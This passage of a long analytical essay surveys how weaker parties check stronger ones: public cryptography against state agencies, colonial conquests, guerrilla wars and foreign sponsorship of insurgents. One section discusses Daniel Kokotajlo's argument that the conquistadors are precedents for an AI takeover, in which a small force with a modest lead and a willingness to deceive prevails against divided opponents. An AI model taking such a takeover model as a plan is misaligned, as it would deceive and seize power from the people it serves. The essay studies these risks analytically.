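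Export controls had much more effect. The United States classed encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could easily export software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. DES allowed 65,536 times as many keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days. A company with foreign customers had to maintain two versions of its product or give everybody the weak one. The controls did harm even after the government relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

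US export controls did not stop people from giving encryption software away. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later exported the program as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

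Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the constitution, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place, and no higher court settled the question. Complaints from American software companies about lost foreign sales probably influenced the government at least as much as Bernstein's case did.

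### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let everyone have strong encryption if the government could keep a copy of the keys. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher that used 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves, decrypt the block and listen in. The receiving chip would not work unless a 16-bit checksum in the block was correct.

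Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the device he tested. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption, and the police could learn nothing from the block. The wait would be too long for most phone calls but might be acceptable for sending a file.

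The NSA could have fixed this flaw in the Clipper chip with a longer checksum. But hardly anyone outside the government wanted to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and foreign customers had even less reason to want one. People who cared about privacy could already get PGP free. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

### Why the public did not have to catch up

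In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine had about 1,800 specially designed chips and tried about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every DES key in just over nine days. It could have tried every 48-bit key, the length the NSA had wanted, in 52 minutes, but trying every 64-bit key would have taken six and a half years.

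Users could strengthen their encryption with much less extra computing than attackers would need to break it. Some already encrypted each message three times with two DES keys, which tripled their work. Coppersmith calculates that this multiplied the number of keys to search by 72 million billion, although an attacker with many matching plain and encrypted messages would need less work. In 2001 the American government adopted a new cipher by two Belgian cryptographers, with keys of at least 128 bits. A machine a billion times faster than the one built in 1998 would need over 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

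The public could therefore constrain the agencies while knowing less than they did. A country that copies a stealth fighter may have to fly it against the original, but a person who wants privacy only has to make her messages impractical for others to read. If an agency had a thousand times as many computers, ten extra bits in the key would cancel out the increase. A small group of researchers can also write software that protects millions of people. Anyone can copy an open-weight AI model just as freely, but having a copy does not by itself make defence easier than attack.

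A longer key may not help if an agency knows a mathematical shortcut. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis and designed DES to resist it, but the public could not check this until 1990. Cryptographers now try to reduce the risk of secret shortcuts by publishing their designs and spending years trying to break each other's, though this does not always find flaws quickly. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a public-key system based on a method from 2011, in about an hour on a single processor core.

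### What agencies could still read

By most measures, public cryptography has become very widely used. According to Google, Chrome users loaded 30 to 45 per cent of web pages over encrypted connections in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020. In 2016, WhatsApp gave more than a billion people end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

Bomgardner nevertheless writes that the NSA continued to succeed in its mission. He was writing for the agency's own history centre, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 support his claim by showing how the agency worked around encryption.

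One method was to weaken the standards that other people used. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It used two fixed values, P and Q. Someone who chose P and Q together could know a secret number linking them, and could use it to work out the generator's next internal state from a short piece of output. The generator hid 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this weakness in 2007.

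The NSA has never confirmed that it had the secret number. After newspapers reported on the Snowden documents, NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. The network-equipment maker Juniper had also used the design, and in 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's Q with their own, so a weakness of this kind helped someone other than its likely author.

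Another method is to break into a phone and read messages before the sender encrypts them or after the recipient decrypts them. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open a dead gunman's iPhone after Apple refused to help. Breaking into phones one at a time costs far more than copying everything that passes through an unencrypted cable, so encryption protects the general public much better than it protects the people an agency targets.

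Encrypting a message does not usually hide its metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Metadata is also easier to collect in bulk than the content of messages. Until 2015, the NSA gathered records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls without having to listen to the calls.

### British orders to Apple and European message scanning

Governments can also pressure the companies that supply encryption. In early 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly ordered Apple to maintain access to files that customers had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts files in iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read them. In February Apple withdrew the feature from British users rather than weaken it, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*.

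Until November 2026, the Home Office refused to say whether the order to Apple existed. A tribunal then rejected its claim that doing so would damage national security. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* explains that the ruling did not cancel the order and that the final hearing is not expected until 2027. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain, but police with a warrant can ask Apple for most of a British user's iCloud files, because Apple now holds the keys. People can still encrypt their files with free software before uploading them, but most will not take the trouble.

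The European Union has been arguing since 2022 about scanning private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's original proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan even end-to-end encrypted services, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. This could be done through client-side scanning, in which a phone checks each message before encrypting it. The message would then not be private even if the cipher worked perfectly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, says the technology for matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) contrasts this view with a 2021 paper in which security researchers called client-side scanning bulk interception spread across every device.

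EU member states moved away from compulsory message scanning in late 2025. Until April 2028, a temporary law lets companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. A sixth round of talks on a permanent law ended in September 2026 without agreement on private chats (Rudl 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. On 1 December, a leak revealed that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' side of the talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning.

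German lawyers warned that this could allow client-side scanning, and more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter opposing it, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. On 2 December the negotiators still hoped to finish by 8 December, but that was far from certain.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Nobody is known to have built one, and NIST believes ordinary ciphers with strong 128-bit keys would still be secure enough, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. A state that built such a machine in secret could read other people's messages without their knowledge, as Britain did during the Second World War.

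This time the public has a countermeasure before quantum computers can carry out the attack. NIST published its first three standards for resisting such computers in August 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to replace the vulnerable methods, which NIST will discourage after 2030 and prohibit under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive American federal systems must use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030.

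The NSA will also require quantum-resistant methods in new national security systems from January 2027, as Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes. The agency's approved list includes methods from the public standards. This is some reassurance after Dual_EC_DRBG, since a hidden flaw in those methods would put American secrets at risk as well.

An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a machine that can. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to switch, its records must stay private for twenty, and a quantum computer appears in fifteen. A record sent just before the switch should stay private until year 30, but anyone who had copied it could read it from year 15, because the hospital's new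 encryption would not protect old copies.

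## Colonial conquest and guerrilla war: when weaker forces failed and when they outlasted stronger ones

Most forces that fought a much stronger enemy in the nineteenth century lost. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) counts 34 very unequal wars between 1800 and 1849, and the stronger side won 30 of them. By the second half of the twentieth century, the stronger side won only about half. Some of the change was due to guerrillas, who usually could not keep an invader out but could make the war last longer than the invader was willing to fight.

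### Steel, smallpox and allies in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. His men had steel swords and armour, while the Aztecs fought with clubs edged in volcanic glass, which cut flesh well but shattered on steel. A few horsemen could scatter a large infantry force on open ground, but they were much less useful in city streets. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed several hundred of them on the causeways across the surrounding lake.

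Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in autumn 1520 and killed its new ruler. Cortés came back the next spring with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He also had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. Spaniards made up at most about one in eighty of his army. The defenders learned to dodge cannon fire and planted stakes in the lake to stop the boats. But the besiegers cut off their food and water, and the city fell in August 1521.

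In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. He left his army camped outside Cajamarca and entered the town's square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed perhaps 2,000 people and took Atahualpa hostage, which made his generals reluctant to attack.

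The Incas did better once they had seen how the Spaniards fought. During a great revolt in 1536, the general Quizo Yupanqui trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges and destroyed them by rolling boulders onto the horses. Then he attacked Lima, on the flat coast, where cavalry broke his army and killed him. Other Incas retreated to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba and kept a small state there until 1572.

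Kokotajlo uses these conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. He was answering a view he attributed to Grace and Christiano, that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. He thinks a moderate lead in technology and strategy, helped by a willingness to deceive, was enough for Cortés and Pizarro. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period.

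One critic, like some readers of Grace's guide, objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. The critic pointed out that Afonso had taken ports rather than conquered whole civilisations. After reading more history, Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

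The order of events gives each explanation some support. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and seized its ruler before smallpox arrived, so disease cannot explain his early success. But he then lost the city and retook it only after the epidemic, with an army that was about 99 per cent local. His allies wanted freedom from the Aztecs and did not see 1,000 foreigners as the greater danger. After the victory, Spain broke its treaties with them and took over the whole region. A small group with better weapons could win because its potential opponents were fighting each other, and a united Mexico would have been much harder to conquer.

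### Omdurman

In Sudan in 1898, the difference in weapons was large enough to decide a battle almost by itself. The Mahdist state had ruled most of the country since 1885, when its army captured Khartoum and killed the British general Charles Gordon. On 2 September, about 52,000 Mahdists attacked about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener at Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum.

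Kitchener had more than 40 machine guns and about 80 artillery pieces, including those on his gunboats. The Mahdists had thousands of rifles too, but most were old and their ammunition was poor. They charged over open ground in daylight, and most who fell were still hundreds of metres from Kitchener's line. About 11,000 Mahdists died, while Kitchener's force had 48 killed and around 380 wounded, a ratio of roughly 230 deaths to one.

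Nearly half of Kitchener's dead belonged to one cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers. They charged with lances and swords into a force of Mahdists hidden in a dry watercourse and lost 21 men in about two minutes. The Mahdist commanders had discussed attacking at night, when Kitchener's gunners would have seen far less, but their ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, waited for morning. He escaped the battlefield, and British-led troops killed him a year later.

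Arreguín-Toft (2001), in an article also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, classes the Sudanese war of 1882 to 1885 as a defeat for the stronger side and the war of 1896 to 1899 as a victory. Britain was much richer than the Mahdists both times. In 1885 a relief force struggled up the Nile by boat and reached Khartoum two days too late to save it, and the British government then decided Sudan was not worth a longer war. In the 1890s Kitchener built a railway across the desert to bring up his guns and supplies.

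### How guerrillas avoid a stronger army's weapons

Machine guns do the most damage to massed troops, so guerrillas spread out. They live among civilians and attack only when they briefly have the advantage, usually against a patrol or supply column. They leave when a larger force arrives. The stronger army still has artillery and aircraft but seldom knows where to aim them.

In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman expressed this in a simple model of an ambush. The guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them. The soldiers cannot see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are:

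- Soldiers hit per hour = *a* × number of guerrillas
- Guerrillas hit per hour = *b* × number of soldiers × number of guerrillas

The number of guerrillas appears in the second line because blind fire hits more people when the area is crowded. The two sides wipe each other out at the same moment if the square of the number of soldiers equals 2*a*/*b* times the number of guerrillas. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.001, then 100 guerrillas can fight 141 soldiers to a draw. If the guerrillas spread over four times the area, *b* falls to a quarter and the army needs 283 soldiers for a draw. But if the soldiers can see their enemies, the second line becomes a constant times the number of soldiers, and spreading out no longer protects the guerrillas in this way.

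According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need somewhere safe, such as mountains, forest or a friendly country across the border, and a population that will feed them, inform them and replace their losses. Because they avoid battle, they cannot defend their own farms, towns and families. An army willing to attack those can make guerrilla war ruinous for the guerrillas.

Russia did this in the Caucasus, where the Murids, a Muslim movement, had fought it since 1830. They ambushed Russian columns in the beech forests of Chechnya and withdrew to mountain fortresses. The Russians cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Britain put Boer civilians in concentration camps to cut off the guerrillas' support. As many as 28,000 women and children died there, which by Arreguín-Toft's account was more than all the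 soldiers killed on both sides, and the Boers surrendered.

### Unequal stakes or opposed strategies

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) argued that strong countries lose to weaker ones because they have less at stake. A strong country fighting a small one abroad is too powerful to expect conquest if it loses, so it has little reason to persist. The war competes with everything else its government wants to pay for, and opposition grows at home unless victory comes quickly. The weaker side is fighting to survive and will bear much heavier losses.

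Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care intensely about distant wars. Britain fought the Boers partly because it thought the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on southern Africa. Mack's theory also does not explain why some small wars end within weeks, before people at home tire of them.

His own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its army. An indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do this by wearing soldiers down, and strong states can do it by bombing cities or terrorising civilians, which he calls "barbarism". He expects the stronger side to win quickly if both use the same approach. If they use opposite approaches, he expects a longer war that the weaker side usually wins because the stronger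 one gives up. In his data, wars lasted 2.69 years on average when the approaches were the same and 4.86 years when they were opposite.

### What the war statistics measure

Arreguín-Toft measures a country's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the result for the stronger side, since a great power has commitments elsewhere, and includes a war if that side is still at least five times as strong. The victory figures in this table come from his book, and the last column is from his article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

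| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Weaker side's share | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. Nearly all the unfinished wars must fall in the last period, so this rule makes the recent increase look larger. The measure of strength also leaves out technology. The article lists the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860 as a defeat for the stronger side. Britain and France won that war, so the stronger side must be China. An army with modern weapons that beats a more populous country therefore counts as a win for the weaker side, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often technological followers succeed.

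Opposite strategies explain little of the trend. Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for the French Ministry of Defence in 2013, notes that it contains only 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies, against 151 in which they used the same approach. The weaker side won 14 of the first group (63.6 per cent) and 35 of the second (23.2 per cent). If those success rates had held throughout, the spread of opposite strategies would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Schu also found that weaker sides using the same approach as their opponents won 7 per cent of their wars before 1850 and 32 per cent after 1950, so something else was also helping them.

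In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They counted a win for the government if it destroyed the insurgents or ended the war without conceding anything, a draw if it met some of their demands, and a loss if it met nearly all of them. Governments won about 80 per cent of the time before the First World War and about 40 per cent afterwards.

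Lyall and Wilson blame much of this on vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers got their food from the villages they walked through, so they had to deal with the inhabitants and got to know them. A mechanised army brings its supplies by truck and travels behind armour, so it learns less about the inhabitants and has more trouble telling insurgents from their neighbours or rewarding the people who help it. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle and found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside help were also more likely to lose. Rough terrain made no clear difference.

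Armies acquired trucks in the same decades that nationalism spread and European empires collapsed, so it is hard to separate these causes by comparing wars across two centuries. Lyall and Wilson therefore also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which patrolled more on foot, had a calmer year around Mosul than the heavily armoured 4th Infantry Division had around Tikrit. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, which may have made it more hostile to any foreign army.

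Later research has complicated the argument. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in wars from 1989 to 2016, although armies that are worse at identifying insurgents would be expected to kill more civilians. This removes one likely explanation of how relying on vehicles leads to defeat, though a poorly informed army can fail in other ways. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* draws on studies of American and British units in Iraq to argue that an army's equipment and the way commanders use it matter together. A unit with armoured vehicles, for example, can still send its soldiers out on foot.

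The stronger side's aims also became harder to achieve. Kitchener could count Sudan as won once he had destroyed its army and put his own officials in charge. After 1945 the great powers rarely annexed the countries they invaded. They usually wanted to leave behind a friendly government that could survive alone, which they could not create just by destroying an army. Weaker forces in Algeria, Cuba and Vietnam had also studied Mao Zedong's victory in China and copied his methods, while the armies of both superpowers trained mainly for a tank war in Europe.

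### The American war in Vietnam

The United States wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, which North Vietnam and the southern guerrillas known as the Viet Cong were trying to take over. When American combat troops arrived in 1965, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 in its armed forces. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the Americans were about fifty times as strong, even with American strength halved.

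The United States first tried to bomb North Vietnam into abandoning the war, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder that ran from March 1965 to late 1968. The bombing hurt and angered the population, but it never led North Vietnam's leaders to consider changing their aims. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, received reports that the destroyed targets had no military value. In 1967 he concluded that North Vietnam might have a breaking point, but that reaching it would mean something close to genocide. American leaders also limited the war because they feared that China would intervene.

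The Americans usually won open battles. North Vietnamese commanders studied these defeats and told their units to get so close that American aircraft and artillery could not fire without hitting both sides. They also put more effort into guerrilla war.

American troops then had to search for the Viet Cong, and they seldom found them. A review for President Richard Nixon in early 1969 reported that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small patrols and other operations over two years had met the enemy. It also found that the communists chose the time and place of about three-quarters of the battles. They could therefore reduce their losses by fighting less. When the Americans did fight, they relied on shells and bombs, which killed many villagers and turned others against the Americans.

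Some methods worked better. The Marines placed platoons in villages alongside local militia and slowly widened the area they protected, but this would have taken many years. The Phoenix programme captured or killed members of the Viet Cong's political organisation. A later Vietnamese foreign minister admitted that it had wiped out many bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft suggests that Phoenix may even have provoked the Tet Offensive, the communists' costly attack on South Vietnam's cities in early 1968. This is unlikely, because the communists were already planning the offensive when the programme began in the second half of 1967.

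Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States had defeated the communists militarily by 1969. North Vietnam withdrew some troops, cut back its operations and waited for American voters to demand an end to the war. The last American combat forces left in 1973, after about 58,000 Americans had died. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put its own side's military deaths at 1.1 million, about nineteen for every American death, though its figure includes the years before and after the American intervention.

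Schu thinks this outcome undermines Arreguín-Toft's theory. If the Americans had won the military contest and still left, willingness to continue mattered more than how the two sides' strategies matched. The Soviet war in Afghanistan raises the same problem, as Arreguín-Toft acknowledges. Soviet forces attacked civilians systematically and badly damaged many guerrilla groups, which by his theory should have brought victory, but Moscow withdrew anyway. Mack's explanation fits both outcomes better. Arreguín-Toft's theory still adds to it, because unequal stakes matter only in a long war, and the guerrillas' tactics made the war long.

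The Viet Cong and North Vietnam could not stop the United States from invading, and they never threatened American territory. North Vietnamese divisions with tanks, not guerrillas, captured Saigon in 1975, two years after the Americans had left. American power elsewhere was largely intact, while Vietnam, the nominal winner, was in ruins. A people could not have counted on outlasting an enemy that intended to settle on their land or did not care what its own public thought.

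### Drones and surveillance

Guerrillas depend on being hard to see, and cheap drones, tapped phones and face recognition could make them easier to find. In Deitchman's model, the army would then aim at people instead of firing blindly into a forest. But an army cannot tell from aerial images whether a man on a motorcycle is a fighter or a farmer, and fighters can go underground.

Mali's army has used Turkish armed drones since 2022. Even so, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda began attacking fuel convoys on the roads to the capital, Bamako, in September 2025, so effectively that the government closed schools and universities for two weeks that autumn. Israel had constant aerial surveillance over Gaza, which covers just 365 square kilometres. But when a ceasefire began in October 2025 after two years of war, armed Hamas men, who had survived largely in tunnels, were openly patrolling the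 streets within days. The territory's health ministry had by then counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths.

Insurgents can buy drones too. In August 2025 more than ten Colombian police officers died in an attack on their helicopter, which officials said rebels had carried out with a drone. In Myanmar, armed groups fighting the military government used commercial drones to help capture a string of towns in 2023 and 2024. The army then acquired many more drones, along with jammers, and retook several of the towns in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the rebels also helped the army, but the rebels' early advantage was in commercial drones, which the army could buy in greater numbers.

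Drones may do more to help the weaker side strike its enemy at home. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack bombers at air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. The Viet Cong had no similar way to attack air bases in the United States. But Ukraine has a national intelligence service and a large drone industry, which few guerrilla movements can match.

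## How far insurgents depended on outside sponsors

North Vietnam outlasted the United States largely with other countries' weapons. Between 1964 and 1975 China sent it about 1.9 million small arms, 64,530 artillery pieces and mortars, and 560 tanks. The Soviet Union sent 340 aircraft and 90 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles between 1965 and 1972. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a study for the American research institute RAND, takes these figures from the strategist Jeffrey Record.

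Two rivals of the United States, China and the Soviet Union, helped check it in Vietnam. Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* describes funding and sheltering rebels as one of the most common ways for states to confront a foreign enemy. A guerrilla victory may therefore be better evidence of what a strong state can do through a weak force than of what that force can do alone.

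### What sponsors supply

Guerrillas can take rifles from the soldiers they ambush, but they seldom capture anti-aircraft missiles or enough ammunition for a long war. A sponsor can provide weapons that let them attack targets they previously had to avoid, and instructors to teach them how to use the more complicated weapons. It can also give them money to pay full-time fighters and buy whatever the sponsor does not send. According to *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001), emigrants are also an important source of money, but insurgents get arms, training and refuge mainly from states.

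Refuge across a border gives guerrillas somewhere to rest, train and treat their wounded. The stronger army can follow them only by attacking another country. In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents whom a neighbour willingly sheltered won 20 wars and lost 12, while those with no refuge won 3 and lost 13. Those whose neighbour could not keep them out won 3 and lost 3. Connable and Libicki suspect that willing hosts make more difference because they usually provide other help too.

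A powerful sponsor can also protect insurgents by vetoing United Nations resolutions, or by making their enemy fear a larger war, as China did for North Vietnam. China had perhaps 150,000 troops there at the peak in 1967. They operated anti-aircraft guns and repaired railways, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South.

### How often sponsored insurgents won

Connable and Libicki compared the outcomes of 89 insurgencies. They give a total for all state-backed insurgents and the number that lost this support. The first row below is the total minus that number.

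| Outside support | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed outcome | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, and it continued | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Only from emigrants or other private groups | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

In wars with a clear winner, insurgents won 86 per cent of the time if their state sponsor stayed and 20 per cent if it left. But sponsors may leave because the insurgents are already losing. A quick victory also gives a sponsor little time to withdraw, so short, successful insurgencies are likely to be counted among those whose sponsor stayed. Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations and not necessarily causes.

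Insurgents without support did badly, though the exact figure is uncertain. The study's table gives them one victory in 13 decided wars, but its text gives three in 18. RAND's *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations* gives 17 per cent, which matches the text.

Reider (2014), in *External Support to Insurgencies*, found that most scholars who had compared several insurgencies thought outside support could be decisive. But Lawrence (2016), in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, sorted 83 conflicts by how much outside help the insurgents had and found no correlation with the outcome. Among the conflicts with clear results, insurgents won 7 of the 18 in which they relied mainly on their own resources, 18 of the 38 in which they had some outside support, and 5 of the 14 in which they had considerable support.

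Lawrence measured the amount of support and did not separate sponsors who stayed from those who left. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because Connable and Libicki's state-backed insurgents won 21 of 32 decided wars even when groups whose sponsors left are included. Lawrence's sample also contained peacekeeping operations and foreign interventions, but he found no correlation when he removed them. The two studies must have classified many of the same wars differently, so the apparent benefit of a sponsor depends heavily on what researchers count as support.

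*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), another RAND study, covered 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. Every government that won had reduced the insurgents' "tangible support", meaning their ability to replace fighters, money and equipment. But insurgents get much of this support from local people, and a winning army usually reduces it anyway, so the finding partly describes defeat rather than explaining it. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), which reports an earlier study of 30 of these wars, has a more useful comparison. Popular insurgents usually had enough supplies and unpopular ones did not, but in the exceptions, insurgents won if they had enough supplies and lost if they did not. A sponsor might therefore keep an unpopular insurgency going.

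The researchers' statistical tests used only 59 of the 71 wars. *Paths to victory*, Paul's summary article, explains that they left out 12 whose outcomes they attributed to the end of colonialism or apartheid. This makes sense in a study of military methods, but it removes many of the wars in which a weaker force drove out a technologically superior empire.

Foreign soldiers can help insurgents more than foreign supplies can. According to The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), no government in the study defeated insurgents who fought alongside professional foreign ground troops unless it had foreign ground troops too.

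### Whom sponsors choose

Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that sponsors were most likely to help moderately strong groups. A very weak group is unlikely to achieve much for a sponsor, while a very strong one doesn't need aid enough to accept its conditions. Sponsored groups should therefore do better than the weakest unsponsored ones even if the aid has no effect.

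Other selection effects instead make sponsors' help look less effective than it is. Salehyan and colleagues also found that insurgents were more likely to get foreign support when the government had it too, so these insurgents face stronger opponents. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, point out that datasets of armed groups have included only those already fighting a civil war. A group that never gets that far because nobody will arm it is therefore not counted as an unsponsored failure.

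### France and the American rebels

The American Revolution shows how a sponsor can both choose a promising side and improve its chances. In 1776, France began secretly supplying the rebels through a trading company created for that purpose. The colonies produced very little gunpowder, and about nine-tenths of what they had in the first two and a half years of the war was imported or made from imported saltpetre. French muskets and cannon that arrived in the spring of 1777 helped equip the army that defeated a British force at Saratoga that October. France then agreed to an open alliance in February 1778.

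The American rebels had kept an army in the field for almost three years before France entered the war in 1778, but they had no navy able to challenge Britain's. In September 1781 a French fleet drove off the British ships that were trying to reach General Charles Cornwallis at Yorktown, Virginia. Nearly half the soldiers besieging him were French, and he surrendered in October. Spain and the Netherlands were also fighting Britain, which had to defend Gibraltar, the Caribbean and India as well. The Americans might have held out without France, but they could not have trapped Cornwallis against the sea. France spent more than a billion livres on the war, and the debt helped bring down its monarchy.

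### Chinese and Soviet aid to North Vietnam

Record's *External Assistance* (Parameters, 2006) presents foreign help as what enables insurgents to succeed. In a later book, which Connable and Libicki quote, he calls it "a common enabler of victorious insurgent wars, though certainly no guarantee of victory". He considers the communist victory in Vietnam a triumph of foreign help. Connable and Libicki agree that without Chinese and Soviet aid, North Vietnam could at best have kept up a small insurgency.

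The last years of the Vietnam War support this view. China sent more equipment in 1972 to replace what North Vietnam had lost in a failed offensive. Meanwhile, the United States was withdrawing its troops and soon began cutting aid to South Vietnam. By late 1974 a fifth of the South Vietnamese air force could not fly for lack of fuel and spare parts, and the army was rationing ammunition. North Vietnam won the following spring.

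For most of the Vietnam War, the United States gave South Vietnam more aid than North Vietnam received from its own sponsors, and it also sent as many as half a million troops. Foreign supplies let North Vietnam fight with tanks and artillery, but they do not explain why its soldiers kept fighting after heavy losses or why South Vietnam became so dependent on American help.

### Did Stinger missiles drive the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan?

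From 1986 the United States gave Afghan guerrillas the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that follows the heat of an aircraft's engine. Until then, Soviet helicopters could attack the guerrillas at low altitude with little danger. Guerrillas near Jalalabad shot down several helicopters with Stingers in September 1986, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989. Many American supporters of the programme concluded that the missile had won the war. A US Army study credited it with about 269 aircraft from 340 shots, but relied largely on the guerrillas' own reports.

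The political scientist Alan Kuperman disputed this conclusion in 1999. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had been looking for a way to leave Afghanistan since 1985. In November 1986 his government set a goal of withdrawing within two years, when the guerrillas had been using Stingers for less than two months. Soviet pilots also adapted quickly by dropping flares to distract the missiles, flying more often at night and staying above the Stinger's range.

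Flying higher made Soviet pilots bomb less accurately and give ground troops less help. The Stinger therefore probably reduced the Soviet advantage in the air without causing the decision to leave Afghanistan. Other foreign help, especially refuge in Pakistan and money from the United States and Saudi Arabia, had sustained the guerrillas for years before the missile arrived.

### Greece after Yugoslavia closed its border

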